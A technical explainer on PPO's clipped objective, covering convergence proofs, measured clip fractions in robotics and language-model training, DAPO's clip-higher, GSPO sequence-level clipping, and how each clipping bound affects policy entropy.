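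The table gives the ratio for a rare action, for which the rescaling hardly matters, with η = 0.01 and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. It leaves out the effect of other samples.

| Advantage | Ratio after 1 step | After 20 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.001 | 1.020 | 1.201 |
| 0.5 | 1.005 | 1.105 | 1.203 |
| 1 | 1.010 | 1.209 | 1.209 |
| 2 | 1.020 | 1.221 | 1.221 |
| 4 | 1.041 | 1.221 | 1.221 |

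After one small step, reinforcement is close to proportional to the advantage. After 20 steps, it still grows with the advantage for advantages below 1 but has saturated for those of 1 and above. After 200 steps, a fortyfold difference in advantage changes the final ratio by only 0.02. That difference is all overshoot past the clipping limit, and with small enough steps the final ratio would depend only on the advantage's sign. A KL penalty would change the last column, because samples with small advantages would settle inside the clipping range.

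This limits Huang and colleagues' explanation of PPO's robustness, because a small weight protects against an advantage with the wrong sign only if training stops early. An advantage of +0.1 that should have been −0.1 raises the action's probability by 0.1% after one step but by 20% after 200 steps.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Liu's results describe a single update and don't show whether many such updates lead to a good policy. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021), the first version of Huang and colleagues' paper, called that question a critical open problem.

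Huang and colleagues prove that PPO eventually reaches the best policy if it stores each probability in a table, knows the true advantages and samples every action in every situation infinitely often. The runs that got stuck in Hsu and colleagues' 100-action task show why the last assumption matters. Huang and colleagues also prove that, with a very wide two-layer neural network instead of the table, the gap between the best policy found so far and the optimal one shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of iterations.

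The clip range ε affects only the constant in the convergence bound, not the rate. Huang and colleagues found this surprising, since ε looks like the counterpart of the KL penalty's coefficient, which does affect the rate. Their explanation is that ε determines how many of an iteration's steps have any effect, while η determines how large each step is.

The rate is the same for every ε partly because of the step size. To get the 1/√T rate, the theorem sets the step size η to 1/√T and keeps the number of steps per iteration fixed. In a long enough run, the steps are therefore too small for the ratio to reach the clipping bound, so ε has no effect. With ten steps per iteration, advantages no larger than 1 in absolute value and ε = 0.2, clipping could never act in a run of more than about 12,000 iterations.

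Other proofs also rely on clipping having little effect. Jin, Li and Wang (2024) show in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* that PPO converges to a stationary point, a policy where the gradient of true performance is zero. This may not be the best policy. A key step in their proof is that a ratio can leave the clip range only if the action's old probability was small compared with how far the weights moved. Fewer actions meet this condition as the learning rate falls. Jin, Li and Wang add that the hinge-loss view helps little for general policies because it relies on the problem being locally convex.

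*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with high probability, the ratios stay below a fixed constant throughout training when the objective has a KL penalty and the policy applies a softmax to a linear function. If the clip range extends past that constant, every clipped update equals the unclipped one.

Exact maximisation, the case Liu studies, also has a convergence theorem. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies PPO to planning control actions and assumes that each iteration finds the maximum of the clipped objective, with ε fixed and unlimited data. The smallest squared gradient found so far then shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of iterations. This happens because the difference between the clipped and unclipped objectives falls with the square of the update's size, so near the old policy,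 a direction that improves performance also raises the clipped objective.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat PPO as a policy gradient method that reuses its samples, without relying on the TRPO motivation. They prove that the error in each step's gradient is at most a constant times the distance the weights have moved since sampling. With exact gradients and a learning rate η, they bound the smallest squared gradient by the sum of two terms. Going from one step per iteration to ten cuts the first term to a tenth but raises the second from zero to 28.5η² times a constant. Reusing samples therefore helps when the learning rate is small. Their model drops every sample whose ratio leaves the range in either direction, so it lacks the corrective gradient of real PPO.

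A narrower clip range can also loosen a convergence guarantee. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyze PPO with a value network that learns alongside the policy, assuming a limit κ on the KL divergence during each iteration. Their bound on the gradient includes a clipping error proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)². At a fixed κ, cutting ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises (1 + 1/ε)² from 36 to 121. This term likely grows because a narrower range removes more of the gradient for the same change in policy. Su and colleagues warn that the result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the actual error grows.

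In *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, Yin Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) study the penalty that language-model training often places on drift from the pretrained model. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over the pretrained model's outputs, they prove that the distance to the best policy shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, given a suitable start and step size. With the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new policy's outputs and is the usual choice, they prove only that the policy converges to a stationary point, and that the constant-factor rate holds once the policy is already close to the optimum.

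The proofs differ most in what they assume about the policy and the advantages:

| Work | Policy | Advantages | Optimisation within an iteration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first theorem | Table of probabilities | True | Mirror descent | Best policy, with no rate |
| Huang and colleagues, second theorem | Very wide two-layer network | Learned by another network | Mirror descent, then fitting the network to the result | Gap to the best policy shrinks as 1/√T |
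| Liu (2026 notes) | Any set of probabilities | Noisy, with known averages | Exact maximum | Form of one update |
| Jin and colleagues | Smooth function of the weights | Estimated, possibly biased | A few gradient steps | Stationary point, up to the bias |
| Döring and colleagues | Smooth, with bounded log-probability gradients | Estimated, with bounded bias | Several passes in shuffled minibatches | Stationary point, up to an error |
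| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Table of softmax scores | Exact | Gradient steps without sampling noise | Best policy or stationary point, depending on the penalty |
| Su and colleagues | Every action keeps a minimum probability | Learned value network | Repeated minibatch steps under a KL limit | Stationary point, up to an error |

A large language model satisfies few of these conditions. Many tokens in its vocabulary have probabilities close to zero, its situations almost never repeat, and its optimiser stops far short of the maximum. The number of steps determines which column of the advantage table a run resembles. In a small test by Su and colleagues, on a chain of eight decisions, clipping never took effect with 16 steps per batch. It did with 64, and errors in the value network changed which samples it affected.

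## How far ratios move and how often clipping acts in real runs

Training runs differ widely in how many update steps they take on each batch. Runs in robot simulations use each sample many times, while many language-model runs use it once. Researchers have logged the ratios in both settings, so we can see how far clipping holds the policy back and which samples it affects.

### Simulated robots

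The oldest measurements come from Schulman and colleagues' test on seven robotics tasks. An objective with no limit on the ratio had an average score of −0.39, below a random policy's 0. Clipping averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3, and versions with a KL penalty scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The differences among the clipped and penalized versions are small given only three runs per task, and the scores come from the same search that picked the best settings.

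The paper also reports that the first iteration on the simulated hopper moved the policy to a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy, where the clipped objective peaked. This is twice the limit TRPO used in its robot experiments.

These scores don't show whether the ratios stayed in the clip range. Wang and colleagues checked this on six robotics tasks, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and ten runs per task. On the hopper, reacher and walker, more than 30% of the sampled actions ended an iteration with a ratio outside the range, and on every task the largest ratio exceeded 4. The 30% figure differs from the clip fraction, the share of samples whose gradient clipping removes, because it also counts rewarded actions that became less likely and penalised actions that became more likely, which keep their gradient.

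By their theorem, the batch's gradient can push a clipped ratio further out. In a count over a million samples, the gradient pointed that way in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

When Wang and colleagues removed clipping, or widened the range to ε = 0.6, the largest ratios grew much larger and training failed on all six tasks, even though they kept the other tricks in PPO's code. Earlier work had credited PPO's performance to those tricks because clipping fails without them, so PPO seems to need both.

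"Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" replaces the flat part of the objective with a downward slope, a change it calls rollback. With an advantage of +1, a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a slope of −0.3, the objective reaches 1.2 at a ratio of 1.2 and falls to 1.11 at a ratio of 1.5. The gradient from a sample whose ratio has left the range therefore pushes that ratio back.

They also built a version called Truly PPO, which measures the change in the policy by KL divergence. Keeping one action's ratio in range doesn't limit the KL divergence, since the policy could keep that action's probability the same and cut another's to zero. Truly PPO therefore subtracts a KL penalty from a sample's objective once the policy has moved too far in that situation and the sample's ratio has moved in the rewarded direction. The table gives the average reward over the last 40% of episodes.

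| Task | PPO | PPO with rollback | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,857 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 94 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,159 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 3,264 |
| Walker | 3,276 | 3,850 | 4,085 |

Each variant beat plain PPO on five of the six tasks, though rollback barely did so on the half-cheetah. Rollback also left far fewer ratios out of range. Part of that reduction may come from a wider range, because the rollback runs used ε = 0.3 and the PPO runs used 0.2 on every task but the humanoid. Rollback gave no significant improvement on Atari games. Wang and colleagues suspect that a ratio limit holds back good actions that start out unlikely, and that enforcing it more strictly makes this worse.

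Keeping ratios in range matters much more in larger networks, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Policy Optimization*. Their method, SPO, replaces the clipped objective with

$$L = r\hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2$$

This objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one. A larger advantage strengthens the gradient but doesn't move the peak. Past the peak, the gradient reverses and pushes the ratio back. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the gradient at a ratio of 1.5 is 1.5 times as strong as it was at a ratio of 1, in the opposite direction. Rollback with a slope of 0.3 pushes back with only 0.3 times the initial strength.

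Xie and colleagues averaged the distance between the ratio and 1 over each batch and recorded the largest average in each training run. With three-layer policy networks, PPO's largest average stayed between 0.16 and 0.23 on four of the six robotics tasks but reached 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. With seven layers, it ranged from 113 to 4,019 across all six. SPO's largest average did not exceed 0.194 at either depth.

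Over all the actions the old policy could take, the ratio averages exactly 1, so its average distance from 1 can be at most 2. A batch average in the thousands must therefore come from particular sampled actions to which the new policy assigns an enormous probability density.

SPO earned more reward than PPO in all eight comparisons where PPO's figure exceeded 100, often several times as much. PPO earned more in three of the four where its figure stayed below 0.25. Modest overshoot thus did little harm, and strictly enforcing the limit sometimes reduced reward. Xie and colleagues left the other settings unchanged as the networks grew, so a smaller learning rate might have prevented some of PPO's failures.

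### Update schedules in language-model training

Xie and colleagues' robot runs make ten passes over each batch of 2,048 samples, and their Atari runs make four passes over 1,024. Published recipes for language models use different settings. The open system in *DAPO* (2025) trains mathematical reasoning with clip-higher, which sets the upper clipping bound further from 1 than the lower one. *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses one update on the whole batch.

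| Run | Clip range | Batch | Minibatch | Update steps per iteration | Passes | Updates made before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first RL stage | −9 to 11 | 8,192 responses | 512 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| *DAPO* | 0.8 to 1.28 | 8,192 responses | 512 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| *GrepSeek* | 0.8 to 1.2 | 256 questions, 5 responses each | 32 | 8 or 40 | 1 | 7 or 39 |
| *MIND* | ε from 0.10 to 0.18 | 128 episodes | 64 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
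| *Last Mile Fine-Tuning* | No effect | Whole batch at once | Same as batch | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The GrepSeek row has two values because its minibatch of 32 gives 8 steps if the 32 are questions and 40 if they are responses. The last column shows how far the training policy has moved from the policy that produced the samples. DAPO's algorithm copies the current weights before each round of sampling, so its data are never more than 15 updates old.

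All five runs make a single pass, so a sample's own reward can't cause its ratio to be clipped. Lambert notes that PPO and GRPO code can omit clipping when each sample gets one gradient step. The omission leaves the update unchanged only if the whole batch goes into that step, as in *Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, which calls clipping redundant for this reason.

The same recipe can take one gradient step per batch or several, depending on the batch size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists GRPO runs with a batch of 512 and a minibatch of 128, and another run with 128 for both. If both numbers count questions, the first setting takes four steps per pass over the batch and the second takes one. Clipping would then do nothing in the second run unless that run made more than one pass.

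The clip range in the DeepSeek-R1 row comes from the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, where the team set ε to 10. The usual formula then gives a lower bound of −9 and an upper bound of 11. Since a ratio can't be negative, clipping never limits how far a token's probability can fall. It limits increases only for tokens that start below a probability of 1/11, about 9%, and become more than eleven times as likely within one iteration, so most tokens are not clipped at all. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the setting crucial, because a lower value can remove the gradients of many tokens and degrade performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

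### How many tokens clipping affects

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found much less clipping when they trained on human preferences with PPO. On average, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time per batch, for every combination of model and dataset they tried. Turning off both this clipping and the clipping of the value network made no meaningful difference to the reward curves, so training didn't need either one.

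Their explanation is that a fine-tuned language model is already a good policy when training starts. It puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so large, erratic updates are less likely than for a robot policy that starts at random. If a token is already likely enough, its ratio also cannot reach the upper bound, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

*DCPO* (2025), a paper on adapting the clip range during training, reports a run with a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model in which about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after roughly 60 steps, and about 97% after 100. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, at most about 5% of the tokens could then reach an upper bound of 1.2. Tokens in penalised responses could still reach the lower bound.

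The share of clipped tokens also changes over a run. *DCPO* finds that with GRPO it rises for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and gradually falls for models of 7 and 14 billion. With DAPO's settings, it rises for all four models, even though the upper bound is higher. A single clip fraction for a whole run can therefore hide a rise or a fall.

Clipping can matter even when the clip fraction is low, because the clipped tokens contribute more to the update. One step pushes a sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose 5% of the tokens have a probability of 0.2, the rest have 0.95, and all advantages are the same size. The push is 0.8 for each unlikely token and 0.05 for each likely one, so clipping exactly the unlikely 5% would remove about 46% of the total push. This may be part of why Ahmadian and colleagues could drop clipping without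 loss while the DeepSeek team saw harm from a narrow range, but the two settings also differ in reward, response length and learning rate.

The tokens whose probabilities clipping stops from rising are unlikely ones, with a mean probability below 0.2 in *DAPO*. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens in rewarded samples that most often had a ratio above 1.28 at step 50 of a GRPO run on a four-billion-parameter model. They include "the", "1", "Let", "We" and "+", along with words that can start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "Instead" and "Since".

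The list ranks tokens by how often clipping removed their gradient, so common words tend to rank high. A common word can still be unlikely at a particular point. A model that usually opens a solution with "Let" may give "We" a low probability there, and a few rewarded solutions that start with "We" would quickly push its ratio past the bound. Clipping then slows changes in phrasing as much as changes in method.

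### Clipping whole responses

Some newer methods compute one ratio for the whole response. One of them, GSPO (*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2025), clips entire responses, and the fraction of tokens it clips is about a hundred times that of GRPO. Changing the clip ranges didn't close the gap.

GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a response's ratio stays close to 1 however long the response is. *What Broke & Why* gives GSPO's published clip range as on the order of 0.0001, about a thousand times narrower than the usual range for tokens. Take a rewarded response of 1,000 tokens in which 20 tokens have a ratio of 1.2 and the others are unchanged. Token-level clipping at 1.2 affects only those 20 tokens, or 2%. The geometric mean is 1.0037, so if GSPO's upper bound is 1.0005, the whole response is clipped and all 1,000 tokens lose their gradient.

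A clip range that suits one kind of ratio fails on another. In the same example, a bound of 1.2 would never affect the geometric mean of 1.0037, but the plain product of the token ratios is about 38 and would lose its gradient at once. *What Broke & Why* warns of both mistakes, with about 0% of responses clipped in the first case and about 100% in the second. A clip range of 0.2 in a settings table is therefore hard to interpret unless the table also gives the kind of ratio.

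GSPO trained more efficiently than GRPO, although it used far fewer tokens for each update. The GSPO paper takes this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The comparison can't show that clipping more tokens helps by itself, because GSPO also changes the weight on each gradient.

### Ratios that start away from 1

Every ratio starts an iteration at 1 only if the code computes the old and new probabilities in the same way with the same weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states this condition and adds that clipping can therefore be switched on and have no effect. In many systems, however, one program generates the responses and another trains on them, so the condition may not hold.

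Thinking Machines' *PPO*, a documentation page for the company's training service Tinker, describes a loss function that computes a probability ratio for each token from the log-probability the sampler recorded and the one the trainer computes. By default, it clips this ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. If the sampler and trainer round differently, the ratio moves away from 1 before the weights have changed.

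Token-level clipping tolerates small differences between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities. A rewarded token's ratio starts above 1.2 only if the sampler's log-probability is too low by at least 0.182, which is the gap between a probability of 0.100 in the sampler and 0.120 in the trainer. GSPO's clip range is much narrower and so much more sensitive to these differences. Suppose the log-probabilities of a 1,000-token response have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The errors largely cancel in the geometric mean, but an error of about 0.0003 remains, which is as large as the clip range. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and an average error of 0.0005 per token could put nearly every response's ratio past one of the bounds.

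Ratios can move much further in asynchronous training, because the samples come from older weights. If a token's probability rises by 5% with each update and the trainer first uses the sample four updates after it was drawn, the ratio starts at 1.216, already above the usual upper bound of 1.2.

Training code can reset all ratios to 1 by recomputing the old probabilities with the trainer's current weights before the first step. The clip range then limits only the movement after that point, and the ratio no longer corrects for the difference between the policy that generated the response and the one being trained.

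### When a sample's own reward meets the limit

The robot runs make ten passes over each sample, so a sample's own reward can help raise its ratio in early passes and lead to its clipping in later ones. Clipping limits the ratio only loosely in these runs, since ratios above 4 occurred on every task that Wang and colleagues tested, and the limit broke down in Xie and colleagues' deeper networks.

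In the single-pass language-model runs, clipping can limit a sample's effect only if updates on other samples have already moved its ratio. In the runs that use GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation still caps the effect of a very large reward. With the usual formula, the advantage can't exceed about 3.87 in the groups of 16 that DAPO and DeepSeek-R1 use, 2 in GrepSeek's groups of five, or 1.73 in MIND's groups of four.

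Clipping hardly acts when the whole batch goes into a single step that starts with the new and old policies assigning the same probabilities, or when the clip range is as wide as R1's. It was also rare in the human-preference runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, where the clip fraction stayed below 5% and training went as well without clipping.

Language-model runs with two to four passes fall between these cases. When a sample is used a second time, its first use can already have helped raise the ratio, as in the robot runs. But one step on one response may change its tokens' probabilities very little when the learning rate is near one in a million, as in DAPO. Most of a token's movement toward its bound would then still come from updates on the rest of the batch, and a larger reward would change the token's final probability mainly through the size of its gradient before its ratio reached the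 bound.

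## Experiments that raise the upper bound in language models

In language-model training, the upper bound mainly stops unlikely tokens from becoming more likely. Several teams have tried raising it to prevent entropy collapse, in which a policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training and stops exploring. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At each position in a text, it is the average of −log p over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities p. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

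### Clip-higher in DAPO

When the DAPO team trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with plain GRPO, entropy quickly collapsed and the responses to some questions became almost identical. GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the responses to it earn the same reward. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same base model.

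*DAPO* attributes the problem to the upper bound and gives the example of two rewarded tokens, one with probability 0.01 and the other with 0.9. With an upper bound of 1.2, the first can rise only to 0.012. The second can rise to 0.999, because its limit of 1.08 is higher than any possible probability. In the team's own run, the clipped tokens had an average probability below 0.2, which fits this account.

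Clip-higher raises only the upper bound, from 1.2 to 1.28. The team kept the lower bound at 0.8 because lowering it would let the probabilities of penalised tokens fall towards zero, leaving the model with fewer responses it could sample. With the higher upper bound, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more diverse.

Clip-higher is one of several changes that make up the full method. The team added them one at a time:

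| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + a graded penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 |
| + dropping questions the model always or never solves | 50 |

The two-point gain from clip-higher measures its effect on top of the first change only, so the table can't show how much the full method would lose without clip-higher, or whether the eight points from the last change depend on it. Two points is also small for this test. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the team sampled 32 answers to each, so a score near 38% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points from sampling alone. Differences between training runs would add to that error. The entropy curves with and without clip-higher are better evidence about clipping than the scores are.

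*DAPO* also describes entropy rising for a bad reason. Many very long responses contained gibberish or repeated words, and GRPO penalized them too weakly because it gives the tokens of long responses little weight. Entropy and response length rose in a way the team considered unhealthy, until they gave every token equal weight.

### What a higher bound changes for one sample

The upper bound multiplies a token's old probability, so the effect of raising the bound depends on that probability. The table shows the highest probability a token can reach before its own gradient vanishes, ignoring overshoot.

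| Old probability | Upper bound 1.2 | Upper bound 1.28 | Upper bound 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.256 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.96 | No limit |
| 0.9 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Raising the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 gives an unlikely token's probability 40% more room to increase in each iteration. It changes nothing for a token with a probability above 0.833, which the old bound never limited. The extra room for the rarest tokens is tiny in absolute terms, 0.0008 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but it compounds over iterations.

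A higher bound also widens the range over which a larger reward brings more reinforcement. In the earlier worked example, the first step pushes the token's ratio past a bound of 1.2 if the advantage exceeds about 2.9. That threshold rises to about 4.0 with a bound of 1.28 and about 5.5 with a bound of 1.4. GRPO advantages in a group of 16 can't exceed 3.87, so with a bound of 1.28, no reward in such a group could trigger clipping after a single step of that size.

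In single-pass training such as DAPO's, the higher bound matters for tokens whose probability has already been raised by updates on other samples. A rewarded token that reaches the last minibatch with a ratio of 1.25 now keeps its gradient, and a larger advantage again produces a larger gradient.

### Why the two bounds affect entropy in opposite ways

The lower bound matters for entropy too, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, showed. They split the change in entropy from one small update into three parts. In the simpler of their two versions, the change at one position is approximately

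$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, d\, \Big( \mathbb{E}[A\,(S - H)] \;+\; p\,\mathbb{E}[A^-(S - H) \mid r < 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}] \;-\; q\,\mathbb{E}[A^+(S - H) \mid r > 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}] \Big)$$

Here η is the step size and d is how often the old policy reaches that position. S is a token's surprise, −log of its current probability, and H is the entropy, or average surprise. A⁺ is the size of the advantage if it is positive and zero otherwise, and A⁻ is the same for negative advantages. p and q are the probabilities that a token drawn from the current policy has a ratio below the lower bound or above the upper bound, respectively.

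The first part is the effect of the rewards without clipping. The second is the effect of the lower bound, which is positive if the tokens below that bound are rarer than average, so that S is greater than H. The third is the effect of the upper bound, which is negative under the same condition.

For example, if one token has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.555. If a reward raises one of the rare tokens to 0.012 at the expense of the likely one, entropy rises to 0.564. If a penalty instead lowers the rare token from 0.01 to 0.008 and the likely one gains the difference, entropy falls to 0.546. The upper bound keeps entropy down by blocking further increases in the rare token's probability, while the lower bound keeps entropy up by blocking further decreases.

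This reasoning holds only if the clipped tokens are the rare ones. Park and colleagues prove that they are after a single update on one sampled token, if one "head" token has nearly all the probability. The head token's probability is too close to 1 for its ratio to pass the upper bound, and with a moderate step size its ratio doesn't fall below the lower bound either, so only rare tokens can leave the clip range.

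The proof requires a dominant head, with a probability of at least about 0.987 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's. Park and colleagues measured how often the top token is this dominant in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model during training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 88% and 97%. The theorem therefore covers most positions, and more of them as training goes on. It doesn't cover the uncertain positions, where much of the choice between lines of reasoning probably happens.

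As a control, the team trained a Qwen model with random weights, whose token probabilities are close to uniform. Its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 epochs, whichever bounds were active. This matches the theory's prediction, but the test is weak because entropy is at its maximum for a uniform policy, where small changes in the probabilities barely affect it. The team also had to narrow the clip range to 0.98–1.02 because clipping almost never occurred with the usual range.

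### Training on random rewards

Correct answers tend to be ones to which the model already assigns high probability, so real rewards affect entropy even without clipping. To separate the two effects, Park and colleagues set each response's reward by a coin flip. The advantage is then independent of the response, so the first part of the formula averages to zero. Any steady trend in entropy must come from clipping or from smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

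In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K questions, tightening the lower bound on the ratio raised entropy, and tightening the upper bound lowered it. Each setting was run with three random seeds. Entropy fell with the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, where the upper bound had the larger effect, and rose with a lower bound of 0.8 and no upper bound.

The decline under symmetric bounds also appeared in small Llama and OLMo models. It persisted when rewards were drawn from a normal distribution or from a Bernoulli distribution with probability 0.3 or 0.7. Adding a KL penalty did not change the direction of either bound's effect.

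A separate set of random-reward runs gave similar results overall. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with both clipping bounds or with neither. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%.

Park and colleagues' formula explains the fall in entropy but not the rise, because it predicts no change when there is no clipping and the rewards are uninformative. Chen and colleagues calculate the next term, which grows with the square of the step size. In a policy with two actions, random rewards without clipping raise entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability above 0.824, and lower it otherwise. Language models are usually above that threshold, which is consistent with the rise in entropy.

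Clipping changes how spread out the policy is, but it is unlikely to explain why some models got better at maths when trained on random rewards. Earlier work had reported these gains and suggested that the upper bound caused them, because it lets the probability of already likely responses rise by more in absolute terms. In Chen and colleagues' runs, accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem benchmark, often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also estimate that the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction the upper bound makes to it.

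Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a strong model. For a group of 16 responses, they calculate how much of the correct responses' advantage random rewards destroy on average. The loss is 4 if eight responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This explains the smoother training of strong models better than it explains their gains, because random rewards on average reinforce correct responses no more than wrong ones.

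Removing the bounds can also make training unstable. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

### One update with and without each bound

Park and colleagues' theory assumes a table of probabilities and a simple update rule. Real training updates a transformer's shared weights using AdamW, a variant of Adam that keeps running averages of past gradients. To check that the bounds still act in opposite directions under these conditions, the team compared single updates that differed only in the clipping rule.

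The experiment started from checkpoints of the three-billion-parameter Qwen model and used real GRPO advantages. All versions shared the first update, where clipping can't have any effect. The model was then copied four times, along with the optimiser's averages, the training batch and the random-number state. Each copy took a second update with no bounds, only the lower bound, only the upper bound or both. The experiment then measured the entropy of all four copies on the same texts.

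The team repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, which contained 396,687 response tokens. The table gives the average change in entropy, in thousandths, from adding each bound.

| Other bound | Effect of adding the lower bound | Effect of adding the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Off | +0.54 | −1.57 |
| On | +0.64 | −1.48 |

The upper bound's effect on entropy is more than twice as large as the lower bound's, and using both lowers entropy by 0.94 thousandths compared with using neither. Each bound has almost the same effect whether or not the other is active, so the two effects nearly add up. This is the paper's clearest evidence that clipping itself changes entropy, because the copies differ in nothing else. The comparison covers only one update at a time, and the paper reports averages without their spread.

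### Do higher-entropy policies solve more problems?

With real rewards, entropy usually falls whatever the bounds are, because training suppresses wrong answers, but the bounds change how far it falls. In Park and colleagues' runs with real rewards, entropy fell even with a lower bound of 0.8 and no upper bound, a setting that raised entropy under random rewards.

To test whether this affects performance, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths, with three runs per setting. They report two scores, each averaged over four benchmarks. Pass@32 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts, and mean@32 is the share of all attempts that succeed. Figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.

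| Bounds | Pass@32 (%) | Mean@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| 0.8, no upper bound | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
| 1.2, no lower bound | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Removing the upper bound increased pass@32 by 5.0 points and left mean@32 about the same, so the model solved more problems at least once without becoming more reliable. The pass@32 gain is about 2.3 times its standard error if the runs are independent, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs per setting. The 3.3-point loss from removing the lower bound is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

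Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On MATH500, pass@32 fell from 88.3% to 85.7% and the standard deviation grew from 1.2 to 11.3 points, which probably means one of the three runs went badly. Removing the lower bound had a similar effect on the standard deviation. A single bound may therefore be enough to control entropy but not to keep every run stable.

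The team also tried 15 combinations of bounds on the three-billion-parameter model, with upper bounds from 1.2 to 1.3 and lower bounds from 0.7 to 0.9. Entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 on GSM8K but showed no clear relationship with mean@32. The tightest lower bound, 0.9, made entropy explode with all three upper bounds, while 0.85 did not. Adjusting the two bounds can control entropy, but a small change can make training unstable.

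Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared four changes to the clipping bounds using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's entropy was about 0.366 before training, and each run made four updates per batch. They averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Setting | Clip range | Entropy | Mean accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
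|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| Clip-Free | None | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

The entropy results agree with Park and colleagues in every row. Loosening the upper bound raised entropy, loosening the lower bound reduced it slightly, and tightening the lower bound raised it. Removing both bounds gave higher entropy than the default, as expected if the upper bound has the larger effect, but far lower entropy than Clip-Higher, which keeps the lower bound. Clip-Higher's entropy gain therefore depends on keeping the lower bound as well as raising the upper one.

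The scores also loosely agree. Clip-Higher solved the most problems at least once, though its mean accuracy was a point below the default's. The paper gives one result per setting with no spread, so differences this small are weak evidence. On tests outside maths, Clip-Higher did worse than the default on both measures.

The same paper shows that entropy also collapses without clipping. With a single update per batch, where the bounds have no effect, entropy was only 0.118. With two updates and the default bounds, it was 0.023, but the extra updates would have changed the policy further even without clipping.

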